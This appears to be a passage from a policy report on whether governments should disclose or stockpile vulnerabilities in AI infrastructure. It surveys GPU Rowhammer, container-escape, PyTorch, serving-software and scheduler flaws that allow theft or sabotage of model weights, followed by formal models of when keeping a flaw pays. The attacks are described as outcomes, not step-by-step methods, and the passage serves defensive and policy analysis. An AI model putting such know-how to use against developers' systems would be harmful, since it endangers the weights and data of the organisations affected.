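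Three papers in April 2026 went further by showing that an ordinary program could use flipped bits to corrupt the tables that record which program may use which part of the GPU's memory, and then take control of the host computer. *GPUBreach* (Lin, Yan and colleagues, 2026) used this access to copy secret encryption keys and a language model's weights from GPU memory.

They also changed one instruction in the copy of NVIDIA's mathematics library running on the GPU. This cut the accuracy of several image models to zero, in some cases from about 80 per cent. The advantage for a saboteur over altering the weights is that a developer who checked the weights would find nothing wrong.

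The other two attacks, GDDRHammer and GeForge, reached the host only when its owner had left the IOMMU off. The IOMMU is the part of the computer that limits which areas of main memory a device such as a GPU can reach. GPUBreach worked even with the IOMMU on. All three attacks needed ECC to be off.

In August 2026 a fourth attack got past ECC as well. Lin, Qu and colleagues (2026), in *GPUThor*, found a way to strike the targeted rows much harder and compared the number of flipped bits with the earlier results:

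| Attack | Made public | Flipped bits per gigabyte on an A6000, ECC off | Most serious result | Works with ECC on? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPUHammer | July 2025 | 16 | Ruins a model's accuracy | No |
| GeForge | April 2026 | 18 | Control of the host, if the IOMMU is off | No |
| GPUBreach | April 2026 | 45 | Control of the host, even with the IOMMU on | No |
| GDDRHammer | April 2026 | 758 | Control of the host, if the IOMMU is off | No |
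| GPUThor | August 2026 | 114,488 | Control of the host | Yes |

The number of flips matters because ECC on these cards can repair only one flipped bit in each small block of data. It detects two but can't repair them, and it may miss three or repair them wrongly. A few scattered flips are therefore harmless, but with more than 100,000 per gigabyte, some will fall in the same block.

With ECC on, the team caused an uncorrectable error on the A6000 about once an hour. Each error stops every program on the card until someone resets it. If recovery took as long as another study measured in the cloud, an attacker who kept causing these errors would make the machine unusable for about five and a half hours a day.

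The team also took control of the host with ECC on. It spent about four days looking for weak spots on that particular card, and the attack then took less than two minutes. The more common version of the attack, which used double errors, worked only with the IOMMU off, but the team found one triple error that worked with the IOMMU on. The team assumed that the attacker was the card's only user at the time, so the results apply better to an intruder on a developer's workstation than to a customer who shares a GPU with strangers.

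None of this yet threatens the chips that train the largest models. H100s and H800s use *high-bandwidth memory* (HBM), which sits in stacks beside the processor, whereas the A6000 uses GDDR6, a type common on graphics cards. The GPUThor team flipped bits on four workstation cards, the A4000, A4500, A5000 and A6000. The A6000 was the only one it attacked with ECC enabled. It got no flips on the A30, the only HBM card it tried, or on the A10, L4 and L40, which are data-centre cards without HBM.

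One failed attempt on one HBM card is weak evidence that HBM is safe. A different pattern of reads might get past the memory's built-in defences, and *GPUBreach* notes that NVIDIA's notice lists several newer generations as possibly affected. From the A100 onwards, NVIDIA's server chips can confine a memory error to the program that caused it, which would weaken the crashing attack. They still use ECC of about the same strength, so the GPUThor team expects triple errors to get through if anyone can cause them. For now, a government could not count on Rowhammer to get into a rival's main training cluster.

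Engineers at AI developers still test code on workstation cards, and smaller companies and universities train and run models on them. An attacker can sometimes get a program onto a card without renting time on it. TNW's *GPUThor breaks the error correction Nvidia recommended against Rowhammer* gives as examples a downloaded model, a software package that a training script fetches, and an AI agent working in a sandbox. An attacker can practice on a gaming card, since HotHardware's *NVIDIA GPU Security Flaw* named the RTX 3060 alongside the A6000 as vulnerable to the April attacks.

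Disclosing a flaw in the card itself helps defenders less than disclosing one in its driver. OSG (2026) relayed NVIDIA's guidance on GPUThor to its members, telling them that a driver update alone would not fully solve the problem. NVIDIA advised switching on both ECC and the IOMMU, watching for memory errors, reviewing which users share a card, and using data-centre products where security matters more. The security team of EGI, a European federation of research computing centres, had responded similarly to the April attack. EGI SVG's *HIGH risk GPUBreach vulnerability* (2026) rated the risk high and advised centres not to share GPUs between customers. These measures lower the risk, but the cards remain vulnerable until their owners replace them.

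The history of these attacks also suggests that an agency can't count on being the only one that knows about them. Separate teams published three similar attacks in the same month. The GPUThor team acknowledged a grant from a programme that Canada's science funding council runs with the Communications Security Establishment, the country's signals intelligence agency. The team reported its findings to NVIDIA in April 2026 and delayed publication until late August at NVIDIA's request. An American agency that had kept the same technique secret would have lost exclusive use of it through a project that an ally partly funded.

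### The container runtime

Most developers and cloud companies give containers access to NVIDIA GPUs through the NVIDIA Container Toolkit, a free program that connects the container to the driver. The toolkit has to reach outside the container to do this, and it runs with high privileges, so a flaw in it can let a job escape the container.

In 2024, researchers at Wiz, a cloud security company, found a flaw in NVIDIA's container toolkit. An attacker who got a machine to run a specially built container could reach the host's entire file system and from there take over the host. NVIDIA released a fix in September 2024, but it was incomplete, and NVIDIA released another in February 2025. In July 2025 Wiz published a different flaw in the toolkit that gave a container full control of the host, and estimated that 37 per cent of cloud environments had a vulnerable version.

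At a company that runs only its own containers, an attacker must first trick an engineer into using a malicious one. A cloud service that rents out GPUs lacks this protection because its customers bring their own containers. A customer who escapes their container could read other customers' data, code and models on the same machine, and might find passwords there that open further machines. Several AI developers may rent from the same service, so a single escape could expose more than one of them.

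Any operator that runs NVIDIA GPUs in containers is likely to depend on the toolkit, whether in Virginia, Paris or Hangzhou. Chinese clusters built on Huawei's Ascend chips aren't affected, since Huawei supplies its own equivalent. The toolkit is easier to repair than the driver, and operators can often update it one machine at a time. However, the failed first fix shows that reporting a flaw to the maker may not close it at the first attempt, even on machines whose owners install every update.

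### Frameworks

Most large developers outside Google build on PyTorch, which Meta created and an independent foundation now runs. OpenAI adopted PyTorch as its standard framework in 2020, and the code DeepSeek released for running V3 also uses it. Huawei, a member of the foundation, maintains an adapter that lets PyTorch programs run on its Ascend chips.

PyTorch saves models in the pickle format, which can hide code, so its developers added a restricted mode that loads only the weights and recommended it for files from untrusted sources. In April 2025 they disclosed that a malicious file could run code even in this mode. Version 2.6 had already fixed the flaw.

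A flaw in the software that opens model files can give an intruder a way into an AI developer's systems, which a driver flaw can't do. Researchers often download other people's models to compare with their own or to build on. If an intruder publishes an attractive model with hidden code, only one researcher has to open it for the code to run with that researcher's access. If the researcher works on a training cluster, the intruder could then use a driver flaw to take over the machine.

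A flaw in PyTorch's file loading would probably affect both American and Chinese developers, including Chinese developers using Ascend chips, because this code does the same job on any chip. PyTorch also contains code written specifically for NVIDIA GPUs, and a flaw there would not affect developers using Ascend. A government assessing a framework flaw would need to know which part of the framework it was in, because two developers can use the same framework without both running the flawed code.

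### Serving software

Serving software has become widely shared within a few years. When DeepSeek released V3, it listed several programs that could run the model, including NVIDIA's TensorRT-LLM and two open-source projects that began at American universities, vLLM and SGLang. SGLang's developers list xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, as a user.

Serving software can also run inside the training cluster. DeepSeek used vLLM to generate the answers from which its R1 model learned, according to the fuller account of the model it published with its *Nature* paper in September 2025. A flaw in vLLM could therefore affect a developer that offers no public service.

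In November 2025 vLLM's maintainers disclosed that a malformed request from a user could corrupt the server's memory, which could crash the server and might let the sender run code on it. The flaw arose because PyTorch's developers turned off a safety check by default in a new version and vLLM's code did not make the check itself. Each project's code could seem reasonable on its own, so a developer that reviewed only vLLM's changes could easily have missed the flaw.

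NVIDIA's Triton Inference Server, which is unrelated to OpenAI's programming language of the same name, had a more serious problem. In August 2025 Wiz showed that an attacker without an account could combine three flaws to take full control of the server, then copy the model, read users' requests or change the answers. Such servers often accept requests from outside, so an attacker could use the same flaws to get in and to reach the weights. NVIDIA fixed the flaws that month, and OSG noted that it released further updates for Triton and TensorRT-LLM along with the driver fixes of May 2026.

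Open-source projects also copy code from one another, including its flaws. In 2024 Oligo, a security company, found that Meta's Llama Stack accepted pickled data over a network connection, so anyone who could reach the connection could run code on the machine. Meta replaced the code that October. In November 2025 Oligo reported that it had found nearly the same code in vLLM, SGLang, TensorRT-LLM and other projects. A comment in one SGLang file listed vLLM as the source. The vulnerable connections normally carry traffic between machines in the same cluster, so an attacker would usually need access to the cluster first.

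Copying makes the overlap larger than a list of products suggests. A Chinese developer might use SGLang and an American one TensorRT-LLM, and a board that compared only the names would miss the code they share. Copying also makes disclosure harder. Under the VEP charter, an agency informs the maker of a product, but informing Meta in 2024 did not protect the users of the other projects. To protect its own side's developers, an agency would have to search for copies and report each one, while a rival that read Meta's fix could search for the same copies.

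### Orchestration

Cluster schedulers are attractive targets because they already have permission to run programs on thousands of machines. Kubernetes, which Google's engineers started and a foundation now oversees, is the most widely used. In 2021, OpenAI described running Kubernetes clusters of 7,500 machines. ByteDance, the Chinese owner of TikTok, reported in 2024 using a customised version to run training jobs on more than 10,000 GPUs.

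In March 2025 Wiz disclosed flaws in a popular Kubernetes add-on that directs incoming web traffic. Anyone who could reach the affected part could run code there and read the passwords and keys stored across the cluster. For an AI developer, these might include the keys to the storage that holds model weights. But a cluster that only trains models has little need for this add-on, and a careful operator would not have installed it.

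Universities and national laboratories have used Slurm for scientific computing for decades. Isambard-AI uses it, and the training code that the Shanghai AI Laboratory published for its InternLM models supports it. In May 2025 Slurm's makers fixed a flaw that let a coordinator, who manages accounts for one group of users, make another user an administrator of the whole system. To exploit it, an intruder would first need a coordinator's account. NVIDIA bought the company behind Slurm in December 2025, so it now maintains the driver, the container toolkit and a leading scheduler. A government aware of a flaw in any of them would know to report it to NVIDIA, but a thief who broke into NVIDIA's records of unfixed flaws would get those for all three.

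OpenAI has said that it used Ray to train its largest models, and ByteDance built its published reinforcement learning software on it. In 2023 security researchers reported the missing authentication in Ray's job service as a flaw. Anyscale, the company behind Ray, disputed that it was one, replying that Ray is meant to run users' programs. The public catalogue still lists the report, marked as disputed.

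Anyscale's point about design was reasonable, because a password on the job service would not have made Ray safe on the open internet. Its other parts were also designed for networks where everyone was trustworthy. But many operators exposed Ray this way, and attackers have since taken over such clusters. The disputed status made this worse, because some security scanners skip disputed entries and so reported no problem. In late 2025 Ray's developers added authentication with a secret token, but operators have to switch it on.

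The software that runs the network between machines also belongs to this layer. The Canadian Centre for Cyber Security's *NVIDIA security advisory (AV26-849)* (August 2026) told users to update NVIDIA's Unified Fabric Manager, which controls the fast connections between GPU servers. Canada could issue this warning only because NVIDIA knew about the flaws. If an American agency had kept them secret, Canadian operators would have depended on Washington to warn them.

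### How the overlap is changing

Chinese developers have reasons to stop using American chips, since export rules limit what they can buy and their government wants them to use domestic products. Huawei reported in April 2025 that it had trained Pangu Ultra, a large language model, on 8,192 of its Ascend chips. In January 2026 the Chinese developer Zhipu said it had trained an image model, GLM-Image, entirely on Ascend hardware with MindSpore, Huawei's alternative to PyTorch.

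The *Financial Times*, citing unnamed sources, reported in August 2025 that DeepSeek had tried to train a new model on Ascend chips but returned to NVIDIA after persistent technical problems. DeepSeek still hoped to run the finished model on Ascend. A flaw in NVIDIA's driver would therefore continue to expose the training work of a laboratory that uses both kinds of chip in this way.

American developers are moving away from NVIDIA too, although none has left it altogether. Google trains its Gemini models on its own chips, called TPUs. Anthropic said in 2025 that it used TPUs, Amazon's Trainium chips and NVIDIA GPUs. If an American agency kept a flaw in NVIDIA's driver secret, some American developers would therefore be at greater risk than others. A Chinese agency could keep a flaw in Google's TPU software secret with little danger to Chinese developers.

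Overlap in chips and drivers is therefore probably shrinking, but no public count shows how fast. The reports from DeepSeek and Moonshot describe clusters from 2024 and 2025, whose owners may have bought different chips since. The owners are unlikely to have thrown the H800s away, because computing power is scarce in China. Even a laboratory that buys only Ascend chips from now on could keep running NVIDIA's driver on its older machines for years.

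The open-source layers show no similar split. Huawei has connected its chips to PyTorch and, since early 2025, to vLLM, because developers want to keep their existing code when they change chips. A Chinese laboratory can replace all its NVIDIA chips and still open model files with the same PyTorch code as an American one. This could change if many developers adopted MindSpore, Huawei's own framework, but Huawei's work on the PyTorch adapter suggests that the company doesn't expect all of them to switch.

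The largest developers write some of these layers themselves. DeepSeek trained V3 with its own training framework, and Meta used its own scheduler for Llama 3. A package's popularity among programmers in general therefore overstates how much the leading laboratories depend on it. A government would need to ask its own developers what they run, which would be easier than finding out what a rival runs.

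A secret flaw in Huawei's driver would give the advantage most like the one the Allies had with Enigma, because few American or allied developers use Ascend chips. The flaw would become more valuable as Chinese laboratories bought more of the chips, but it would usually help only an intruder who was already inside the system. Both sides are more likely to share the software that could let the intruder in, such as a framework that opens a malicious file or a server that answers outside requests.

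| Layer | Overlap between American, allied and Chinese developers | What demonstrated flaws allowed | Who can fix them |
|---|---|---|---|
| NVIDIA and AMD drivers and firmware | Large on existing clusters, probably shrinking | Control of a machine from an ordinary account, or access to another customer's data | The chip maker, after which operators must install the update |
| GPU memory | Large for workstation cards, with no successful attack shown on HBM | Ruined or stolen models and control of the host | Chip and memory makers, in new products, while owners can only reduce the risk |
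| NVIDIA Container Toolkit | Large wherever containers use NVIDIA GPUs | Escape from a container to the host and other customers' jobs | NVIDIA |
| PyTorch | Very large, including on Ascend for code that doesn't depend on the chip | Code that runs when someone opens a malicious model file | The project's maintainers, with help from anyone who offers a repair |
| Serving software | Large, and larger than product names suggest because projects copy code | Control of the server, theft of the model and altered answers | The maintainers of each project that has the code |
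| Kubernetes, Slurm and Ray | Large, though leading developers customise or replace them | Stolen keys, administrator rights or control of jobs across a cluster | The maintainers or, for an exposed Ray cluster, its operator |
| Huawei's Ascend drivers and software | Small, with most users in China | No comparable public demonstration considered here | Huawei |

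## Formal models of when keeping a flaw pays

Suppose the agency that found the GPU driver flaw wants to save it for an operation against the rival laboratory in two years. Whether it should wait depends on who else is likely to find the flaw and when, and a short calculation shows how favorable the odds must be.

### A break-even model

The model starts from three quantities:

- *h* is the yearly rate at which a hostile party gets the flaw, whether by finding it, stealing it from the agency or picking up a leaked copy.
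- *f* is the yearly rate at which a friendly party, such as the maker or an independent researcher, finds the flaw and has it fixed.
- *T* is the number of years the agency waits before using the flaw.

A low rate is about the same as the yearly chance of the event, so h = 0.05 means roughly a 5 per cent chance each year. At a rate of 1.0, the event takes a year on average and has a 63 per cent chance of happening within the first year.

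If the rates stay constant and nobody's search affects anyone else's, the chance that the flaw is still secret after T years is

e^(−(h+f)T)

and the chance that a hostile party gets it first is

h/(h+f) × (1 − e^(−(h+f)T)).

The part in brackets is the chance that somebody gets the flaw before T, and the fraction in front is the hostile parties' share of that chance. If a friendly party gets the flaw first, the agency loses its operation but its own side suffers no break-in.

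Now let B be the value of the operation and L the loss from a hostile break-in. The expected gain from keeping the flaw is B times the chance that it is still secret. The expected loss is L times the chance that a hostile party gets it first. Keeping the flaw pays if the gain is larger, which means that

B/L > h/(h+f) × (e^((h+f)T) − 1).

The right-hand side is the break-even ratio. The table works it out for four cases, all with invented numbers.

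| Case | h | f | T | Hostile party gets it first | Still secret at T | Break-even B/L |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow discovery | 0.05 | 0.10 | 2 years | 9% | 74% | 0.12 |
| Fast discovery | 0.5 | 1.0 | 2 years | 32% | 5% | 6.4 |
| Fast discovery, short wait | 0.5 | 1.0 | 3 months | 10% | 69% | 0.15 |
| Slow hostile discovery, fast friendly discovery | 0.05 | 1.0 | 2 years | 4% | 12% | 0.34 |

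With slow discovery, keeping the flaw secret for two years makes sense if the operation's value exceeds about 12 per cent of the loss from a break-in. With fast discovery, its value must exceed about 6.4 times the loss. The slow case is already a little pessimistic by past standards, because *SoK* (2026), a survey of how well AI models find flaws, cites an estimate that others rediscover about 5.7 per cent of privately held zero-days each year.

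Multiplying both rates by ten has the same effect as waiting ten times as long. An agency facing fast discovery could keep a flaw for about ten weeks with the same odds as keeping it for two years under slow discovery. Keeping a flaw can therefore still make sense when discovery is faster, but for less time. The VEP board's yearly review would be too infrequent in the fast case, because a hostile party would have a 26 per cent chance of getting the flaw before the first review.

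AI could cause this kind of change. *When Discovery Outpaces Remediation* (2026), a mathematical model of flaws in connected systems, represents AI as a factor, k, that multiplies the rate at which searchers find the remaining flaws. A k of ten would turn the slow case into the fast one. In the same model, new code and updated dependencies keep adding flaws, so the supply need not run out. An agency whose secrets expire sooner can therefore also replace them sooner, and it gives up less when it discloses one.

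However, k may not be the same for everyone. If rival agencies have better AI tools than the maker and independent researchers, h rises faster than f. If h is 0.5 and f is still 0.10, a hostile party would get the flaw first within two years in 58 per cent of cases.

More friendly finders also raise the break-even ratio, because they reduce the agency's chance of carrying out its operation proportionally more than they reduce the risk of a hostile break-in. In the last row of the table, the chance of carrying out the operation falls from 74 to 12 per cent, while the risk of a hostile break-in falls from 9 to 4 per cent. Keeping the flaw therefore offers less in return for the risk, although an agency that keeps it anyway does less harm than it would with fewer friendly finders.

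### What the model leaves out

In the model, the agency gets nothing from the flaw until T. An agency that can use it immediately gains sooner and could then disclose it, as Daniel suggested. But each use might reveal the exploit to the target, which raises h.

The model also understates the value of secrecy because of two omissions. First, it counts every hostile discovery as a break-in, though a rival that finds the flaw may never use it. If only half of hostile discoveries led to a break-in, the break-even ratios would fall by half, to 0.06 and 3.2. Second, it leaves out the possibility that the operation may still work after a third party has found the flaw, as long as that party keeps quiet and the target learns nothing.

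The model also omits the patch gap by treating disclosure as if it made everyone safe at once. Let g be the chance of a hostile break-in during the patch gap. Disclosing the flaw today exposes the agency's side to that risk immediately. Keeping the flaw mostly postpones the risk, because the patch gap comes anyway when a friendly party finds the flaw or the agency discloses it at T. Keeping the flaw avoids the patch gap only if a hostile party has already broken in, so the break-even ratio is multiplied by 1 − g. With g = 0.2, it falls from 0.12 to 0.09 in the slow case and from 6.4 to 5.1 in the fast one.

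This result assumes that the patch gap is as dangerous at T as it is today, but it may be getting more dangerous. *Certifying Ghosts* (2026), a paper on AI and the EU's Cyber Resilience Act, replots public data on 3,549 flaws and their exploits. For the median exploited flaw in 2025, attacks began no later than the day the flaw became public. That figure partly reflects rounding times to whole days, and the data leave out flaws that nobody exploited. They also don't show that AI caused the change. Still, if g rises every year, a government that postpones disclosure leaves its developers with a more dangerous patch gap.

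*The Oracle's Gambit* (Landolt, Lorenz and colleagues, 2026) models, in weekly steps, the race between a defender repairing a flaw and an attacker exploiting it. The defender has to find the flaw, write, test and release a fix, and then wait for users to install it. The attacker has to find the flaw and build an exploit, or can work backwards from the released fix. Each weekly attempt at a stage succeeds with a probability that depends on that side's AI model.

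With the probabilities given for Claude Mythos Preview, the strongest model in the study, an attacker starting from nothing needs about seven weeks on average to build a working exploit, while a maker starting from nothing needs about ten weeks to release a fix. If a government tells the maker about the flaw, the maker also needs only about seven weeks, so the fix and the exploit are ready at roughly the same time. But users take up to nine more weeks to install the fix, and the attacker can still use the exploit during this patch gap. These averages overstate the danger from a randomly chosen flaw, because the attacker in the formal model searches for this particular flaw from the start.

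The probabilities are also weakly supported. The AI model GPT-5.1 produced them by playing five imaginary security experts after reading benchmark results. The nine-week installation time comes from industry figures for software in general, and a large AI developer could be much faster if it were willing to interrupt its training runs.

Landolt and colleagues' main finding is that defenders' losses depend more on the two sides' relative ability than on how capable both are. When both sides moved from GPT-4o, the weakest model in the study, to Mythos Preview, attacks became more frequent but defenders' losses hardly changed. When defenders had the newer model and attackers only the previous one, defenders' losses fell by more than a quarter. So if AI raises h and f together, defenders may be no better off, even though they find more flaws.

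### When one side has more to lose

In the break-even formula, the loss L depends on what the agency's own side has on its machines. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that the leading side's models are worth 10 and the trailing side's are worth 1, and that each government has found the same driver flaw and could use it to steal the other's models. B/L is then 0.1 for the leading side, which should disclose the flaw even when discovery is slow, and 10 for the trailing side, which gains from keeping it even when discovery is fast.

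Both governments face the same flaw and the same rates, but they reach opposite answers because one owns a better model. A leading state might still keep the flaw if it wanted something other than the rival's weights. Early warning of the rival's progress, or the means to halt a dangerous training run, could be worth far more to it than a copy of an inferior model.

The loss is smaller if only some of a side's developers run the component. Suppose a quarter of the leading side's models, by value, are on machines with the faulty driver, and the rest run on other chips. L then falls from 10 to 2.5, and B/L rises to 0.4. Keeping the flaw now has a net benefit if discovery is slow, but not if it is fast.

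Scaling the loss by the exposed share works better for sabotage than for theft. An intruder who can reach a quarter of developers can spoil roughly a quarter of the work. But if developers have models of similar quality, a thief who reaches just one can get most of what there is to steal. For theft, the agency should therefore base its estimate on the quality of the best exposed model rather than the share of developers running the component. It also has to decide whether to include allied developers' models in L.

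### Two states that both find flaws

The rival also chooses whether to disclose or keep the flaws it finds, but the break-even model treats its behaviour as fixed. Moore, Friedman and Procaccia (2010), in *Would a ‘Cyber Warrior’ Protect Us?*, analysed the choice as a game between two states. One state finds a flaw first with probability p and the other with probability 1 − p, where p depends on their skill. The finder can disclose the flaw or stockpile it. If it stockpiles the flaw, the other state may find it too and then has the same choice. Neither state knows whether it found the flaw first.

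The payoffs depend on who ends up with the secret. While the flaw stays open, each state suffers harm δ (between 0 and 1) from criminals and others.

| Outcome | Payoff to each state |
|---|---|
| Either state discloses the flaw | 0 for both |
| Only one state has it | 1 − δ for that state, −1 − δ for the other |
| Both states stockpile it | −δ for both |

Moore and colleagues looked for equilibria, pairs of choices where neither state would gain by changing its choice alone. For evenly matched states, it is an equilibrium for both to stockpile if δ is at most one third. Above that, one state discloses and the other stockpiles. If one state is twice as good at finding flaws as the other, the weaker one starts to disclose when δ passes 0.2.

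Disclosure by both states is an equilibrium only if δ equals 1. If a state knows that its rival discloses everything, the worst outcome of stockpiling a flaw is that the rival also finds it and has it fixed. The state therefore loses nothing by stockpiling and may gain an advantage. By this reasoning, a mutual promise to disclose every shared flaw in the AI stack would not hold without enforcement.

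In a variation, Moore and colleagues separated the chance of rediscovery, r, from the states' skill. Under their formulas, when two states are evenly matched, stockpiling by both is stable up to a δ of about 0.82 if r is 0.1, but only up to about 0.05 if r is 0.9. Frequent rediscovery makes disclosure much more attractive, as in the break-even model. They took r to be near 0.1 for Windows flaws.

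They expected r to be close to 1 for the control systems of factories and power grids, which were widely known to be insecure, and so expected states to hold back from attacking them. They noted that few, if any, such attacks had come to light. But Stuxnet, a worm that damaged uranium centrifuges through an Iranian plant's control system, became public that same year. It counts against the idea that easily found weaknesses make states cautious, though not decisively, since the worm also relied on secret flaws in Windows.

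They also analysed a game in which states attack instead of only stockpiling flaws. If both have found the flaw, the first to strike wins. Evenly matched states both choose to attack, and a state that expects to be quicker than its rival always attacks, whatever its skill at finding flaws.

Several of the model's assumptions fit AI developers poorly. The model assumes that both states run the same software throughout, which isn't true of a Chinese laboratory that has moved to Ascend chips. It also assumes that the maker fixes a disclosed flaw at once, and that a state can't protect itself and still attack, because any fix reaches both sides. The last assumption fairly describes Windows, but a few large developers could quietly repair their own copies of an open-source program such as vLLM. Moore and colleagues thought that such secret patching would make adversaries suspicious.

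The weakest assumption is that both states gain and lose the same amount. When both hold the flaw, the gain of 1 and the loss of 1 cancel out, leaving −δ. If one state would lose L instead of 1, its payoff in that case becomes 1 − L − δ. If the states are evenly matched and δ is zero, a state that would lose more than 1.5 times what it could gain does better to disclose, even though its rival stockpiles everything. The side with the more valuable models therefore has a reason to disclose that is absent from the original game, while its rival has no such reason and keeps stockpiling. Moore and colleagues named unequal harms as a possible extension of their model.

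They acknowledged another limit of the game. The state predicted to disclose flaws is often the one that is worse at finding them, so it would seldom have any to disclose.

### When to use a flaw

A government that has decided to keep a flaw still has to choose when to use it. Axelrod and Iliev (2014), in *Timing of cyber conflict*, worked out the best time from two properties of what they call a resource, meaning a way into a target's systems:

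- *Persistence*, P, is the chance that the resource will still work next year if its owner doesn't use it.
- *Stealth*, S, is the chance that it will still work next year if its owner does use it.

The owner knows what is at stake this year, but for future years knows only how likely each level of stakes is. The best policy is to set a threshold and use the resource whenever the stakes reach it. If q is the chance that they do so in a given year, G the average gain when they do, and w a discount for gains that come later, the value of the resource is

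V = qG / (1 − wP + qw(P − S)).

An owner who sets a higher threshold for using a flaw will use it less often and for larger gains, but risks losing the flaw while waiting.

Axelrod and Iliev illustrated this with a die rolled each year to set the stakes. They set w at 0.9 and assumed that using the resource halves its chance of lasting another year. If persistence is 0.4 or less, the owner should use the resource on any roll, even a 1. If persistence is 0.8 or 0.9, the owner should wait for at least a 3, and if the resource is sure to last, it should wait for at least a 4. High stealth favors acting sooner. At a persistence of 0.8 and a stealth of 0.7, the owner should act on any roll, because it will probably be able to act again. If rare events, such as wars and crises, matter far more than common ones, the owner should wait longer.

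If a flaw stops being useful once any other party discovers it, its persistence in this model is e^(−(h+f)) over one year, or about 0.86 when discovery is slow and 0.22 when it is fast. In the die example, the owner would wait for a roll of at least 3 in the slow case and act on any roll in the fast one. Axelrod and Iliev likewise concluded that, in the market for zero-days, owners will use their flaws sooner as people put more effort into finding them. If AI systems find flaws much faster, governments may therefore keep smaller stockpiles and attack more readily.

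The evidence for the model is thin. Axelrod and Iliev applied it to Stuxnet, which used four zero-days and avoided detection for 17 months. They inferred that its stealth was high and its persistence low, since the discovery of any of the flaws could have spoiled the attack. Under the model, those values favour early use, which is apparently what happened, but they estimated both properties after the event. They also discussed China's halt of rare-earth exports to Japan in 2010, where the model favoured waiting, and concluded that China had acted too soon. A few cases chosen this way are a weak test of the model, because a mismatch can be treated as the state's mistake.

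The model's weakest assumption, when applied to AI developers, is that an unfixed flaw does its owner no harm. Axelrod and Iliev modelled only the attacker's side and left a version with two vulnerable sides to later work. In the GPU driver example, each further year of secrecy also exposes the agency's own developers to an expected loss of roughly h times L. Including that loss would reduce the value of waiting, and so favour either using the flaw sooner or disclosing it.

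The die also fits AI models badly because each roll is independent of the last, while a rival's next model will probably be more valuable than its current one. That gives an agency a reason to wait, but the same growth in value raises what its own side could lose. Stealth also matters less if the aim is theft, since copying the weights once may be enough.

### Comparing stockpiles without revealing them

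The models above need an estimate of how likely a rival is to know of the same flaw. ExTRUST, a cryptographic system that Reinhold and colleagues designed, would let states check whether they know of the same flaws. The designers assumed that states know a withheld flaw endangers their own systems. They also assumed that a state will be more willing to disclose a flaw that another state knows of, because the flaw may no longer work as intended and fixing it stops everyone from using it.

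Each state writes a standard description of every flaw it holds, giving the type of weakness, the product and the name of the faulty function. Reinhold and colleagues built a prototype that scrambles each description into a fixed code and compares the codes. They found it unsafe because a state could scramble every plausible description itself and look for matches with the other states' codes.

Their final design uses multi-party computation, in which several parties jointly calculate a result without showing one another their data. For each flaw, a state enters a description and two random keys. The calculation publishes one key if another state has entered the same flaw, and the other key if not. Everyone sees the published keys, but only the state that entered a key knows which flaw it refers to. States also add dummy entries to hide how many flaws each has.

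Reinhold and colleagues estimated that a comparison among five states with up to 500 flaws each would take about 31 minutes, and that one among 15 states with up to 1,000 flaws each would take about eight hours. They based these estimates on timing a random calculation of the right size instead of a complete system. Either time would be acceptable for a weekly check.

In the break-even model, a match replaces a guess about h with the knowledge that another state already has the flaw. It doesn't reveal which state, so in a group of five, a match with an ally looks the same as a match with a rival, although the danger is very different. The absence of a match is weaker evidence, because criminals and states outside the scheme may have the flaw, and someone may find it the next day.

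The standard descriptions would also miss some matches in the AI stack. If two agencies found the same copied code, one in vLLM and the other in SGLang, they would enter different product names. For closed firmware, the agencies may not know the maker's name for the faulty function and would each have to invent one. Reinhold and colleagues accepted missed matches to avoid false ones, which would soon drive states away.

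Open-source components raise the opposite problem. Anyone can read the names of PyTorch's functions, so a state could enter flaws it hasn't found and learn from the matches where others have found something. The cryptography protects the entries but doesn't check that they are genuine. Guessing on a large scale would take a conspicuous number of entries, but a few good guesses could pass unnoticed.

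The weakest assumption for rival AI projects is that states would disclose a flaw after a match. Both holders learn of the match at the same time, so each knows that its flaw may not last. In Axelrod and Iliev's model, low persistence is a reason to use a flaw immediately, so a state that wanted a rival's model weights might attack that day and report the flaw afterwards. ExTRUST identifies the shared flaws, but the states that hold them decide what to do with each one.

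## How often someone else finds the same flaw

States don't compare their stockpiles, so nobody can count directly how often two states hold the same flaw. Researchers have studied this indirectly by checking a private collection of exploits against public records and by counting how often different people report the same flaw to the software's maker. The two main studies date from 2017, before AI systems could find flaws in large numbers.

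### A private collection of exploits

*Zero Days, Thousands of Nights*, a RAND study by Ablon and Bogart (2017), examined exploits from a research group it called BUSBY to protect the group's identity. Some of BUSBY's researchers had worked for states, and states used many of its products, so its collection probably resembles an intelligence agency's more closely than any public database does. The study covered 207 exploits from 2002 to 2016 and left out another 20 or 30 that were too sensitive to share.

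Three analysts searched the web, mailing lists and databases of known flaws, spending 30 to 45 minutes on each exploit, to see whether an outsider had published the flaw it used. If so, they counted the exploit as dead from the date of publication. For the 127 exploits with complete dates, the average life was 6.9 years, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 5.4 to 8.8 years. A quarter of the exploits died within about 18 months, and a quarter lasted more than nine and a half years. Many were still secret when the study ended, so Ablon and Bogart extrapolated by assuming that an exploit's chance of dying stays the same from year to year.

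They also calculated how much of a stockpile outsiders would find and publish between regular clear-outs of dead exploits. The median was 5.76 per cent with clear-outs a year apart and 0.87 per cent with clear-outs 90 days apart. With no clear-outs, about 40 per cent of the collection died over the 14 years.

These numbers seem to support keeping flaws secret. Lawfare's *Adding Data to the VEP Debate* pointed out that if rediscovery is rare enough and flaws last long enough, a review board acting in good faith would seldom vote to disclose any flaw in the NSA's stockpile.

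But 5.76 per cent is probably too low a figure for that argument. At a constant rate, an average life of 6.9 years implies that outsiders find about 13.5 per cent of the surviving exploits each year, more than twice as many. Both figures come from BUSBY's files, but the lower one is a median across separate years. The years varied widely, and a few in which outsiders found unusually many flaws hardly affect the median. The lower figure also covers a larger set of exploits, including some whose status the analysts couldn't settle. The 90-day figure is an even worse guide. For 30-day periods the median was zero, because outsiders found nothing in most months, although they eventually found more than 60 of the flaws.

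Ablon and Bogart looked for features that would predict how long an exploit would last and found none that were statistically significant. Exploits for open-source software lasted about as long as those for closed software (6.5 and 6.9 years). The sample was small, so they could have missed real differences, but the result gives a review board no reason to expect a flaw in PyTorch to stay secret for less time than one in NVIDIA's driver. Exploits that BUSBY had bought from outsiders lasted only 1.4 years on average, which is consistent with the concern that a broker's other customers may have the same flaw.

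### Repeated reports to the maker

Herr, Schneier and Morris (2017), in *Taking Stock*, searched the records of four products for flaws that more than one party had reported. They included only flaws of high or critical severity, except in OpenSSL, a free encryption library, where they also included medium ones. They counted a flaw as found more than once only if different parties reported it before its fix became public, since hardly anyone reports a flaw after that.

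| Product | Period | Flaws | Reported more than once | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
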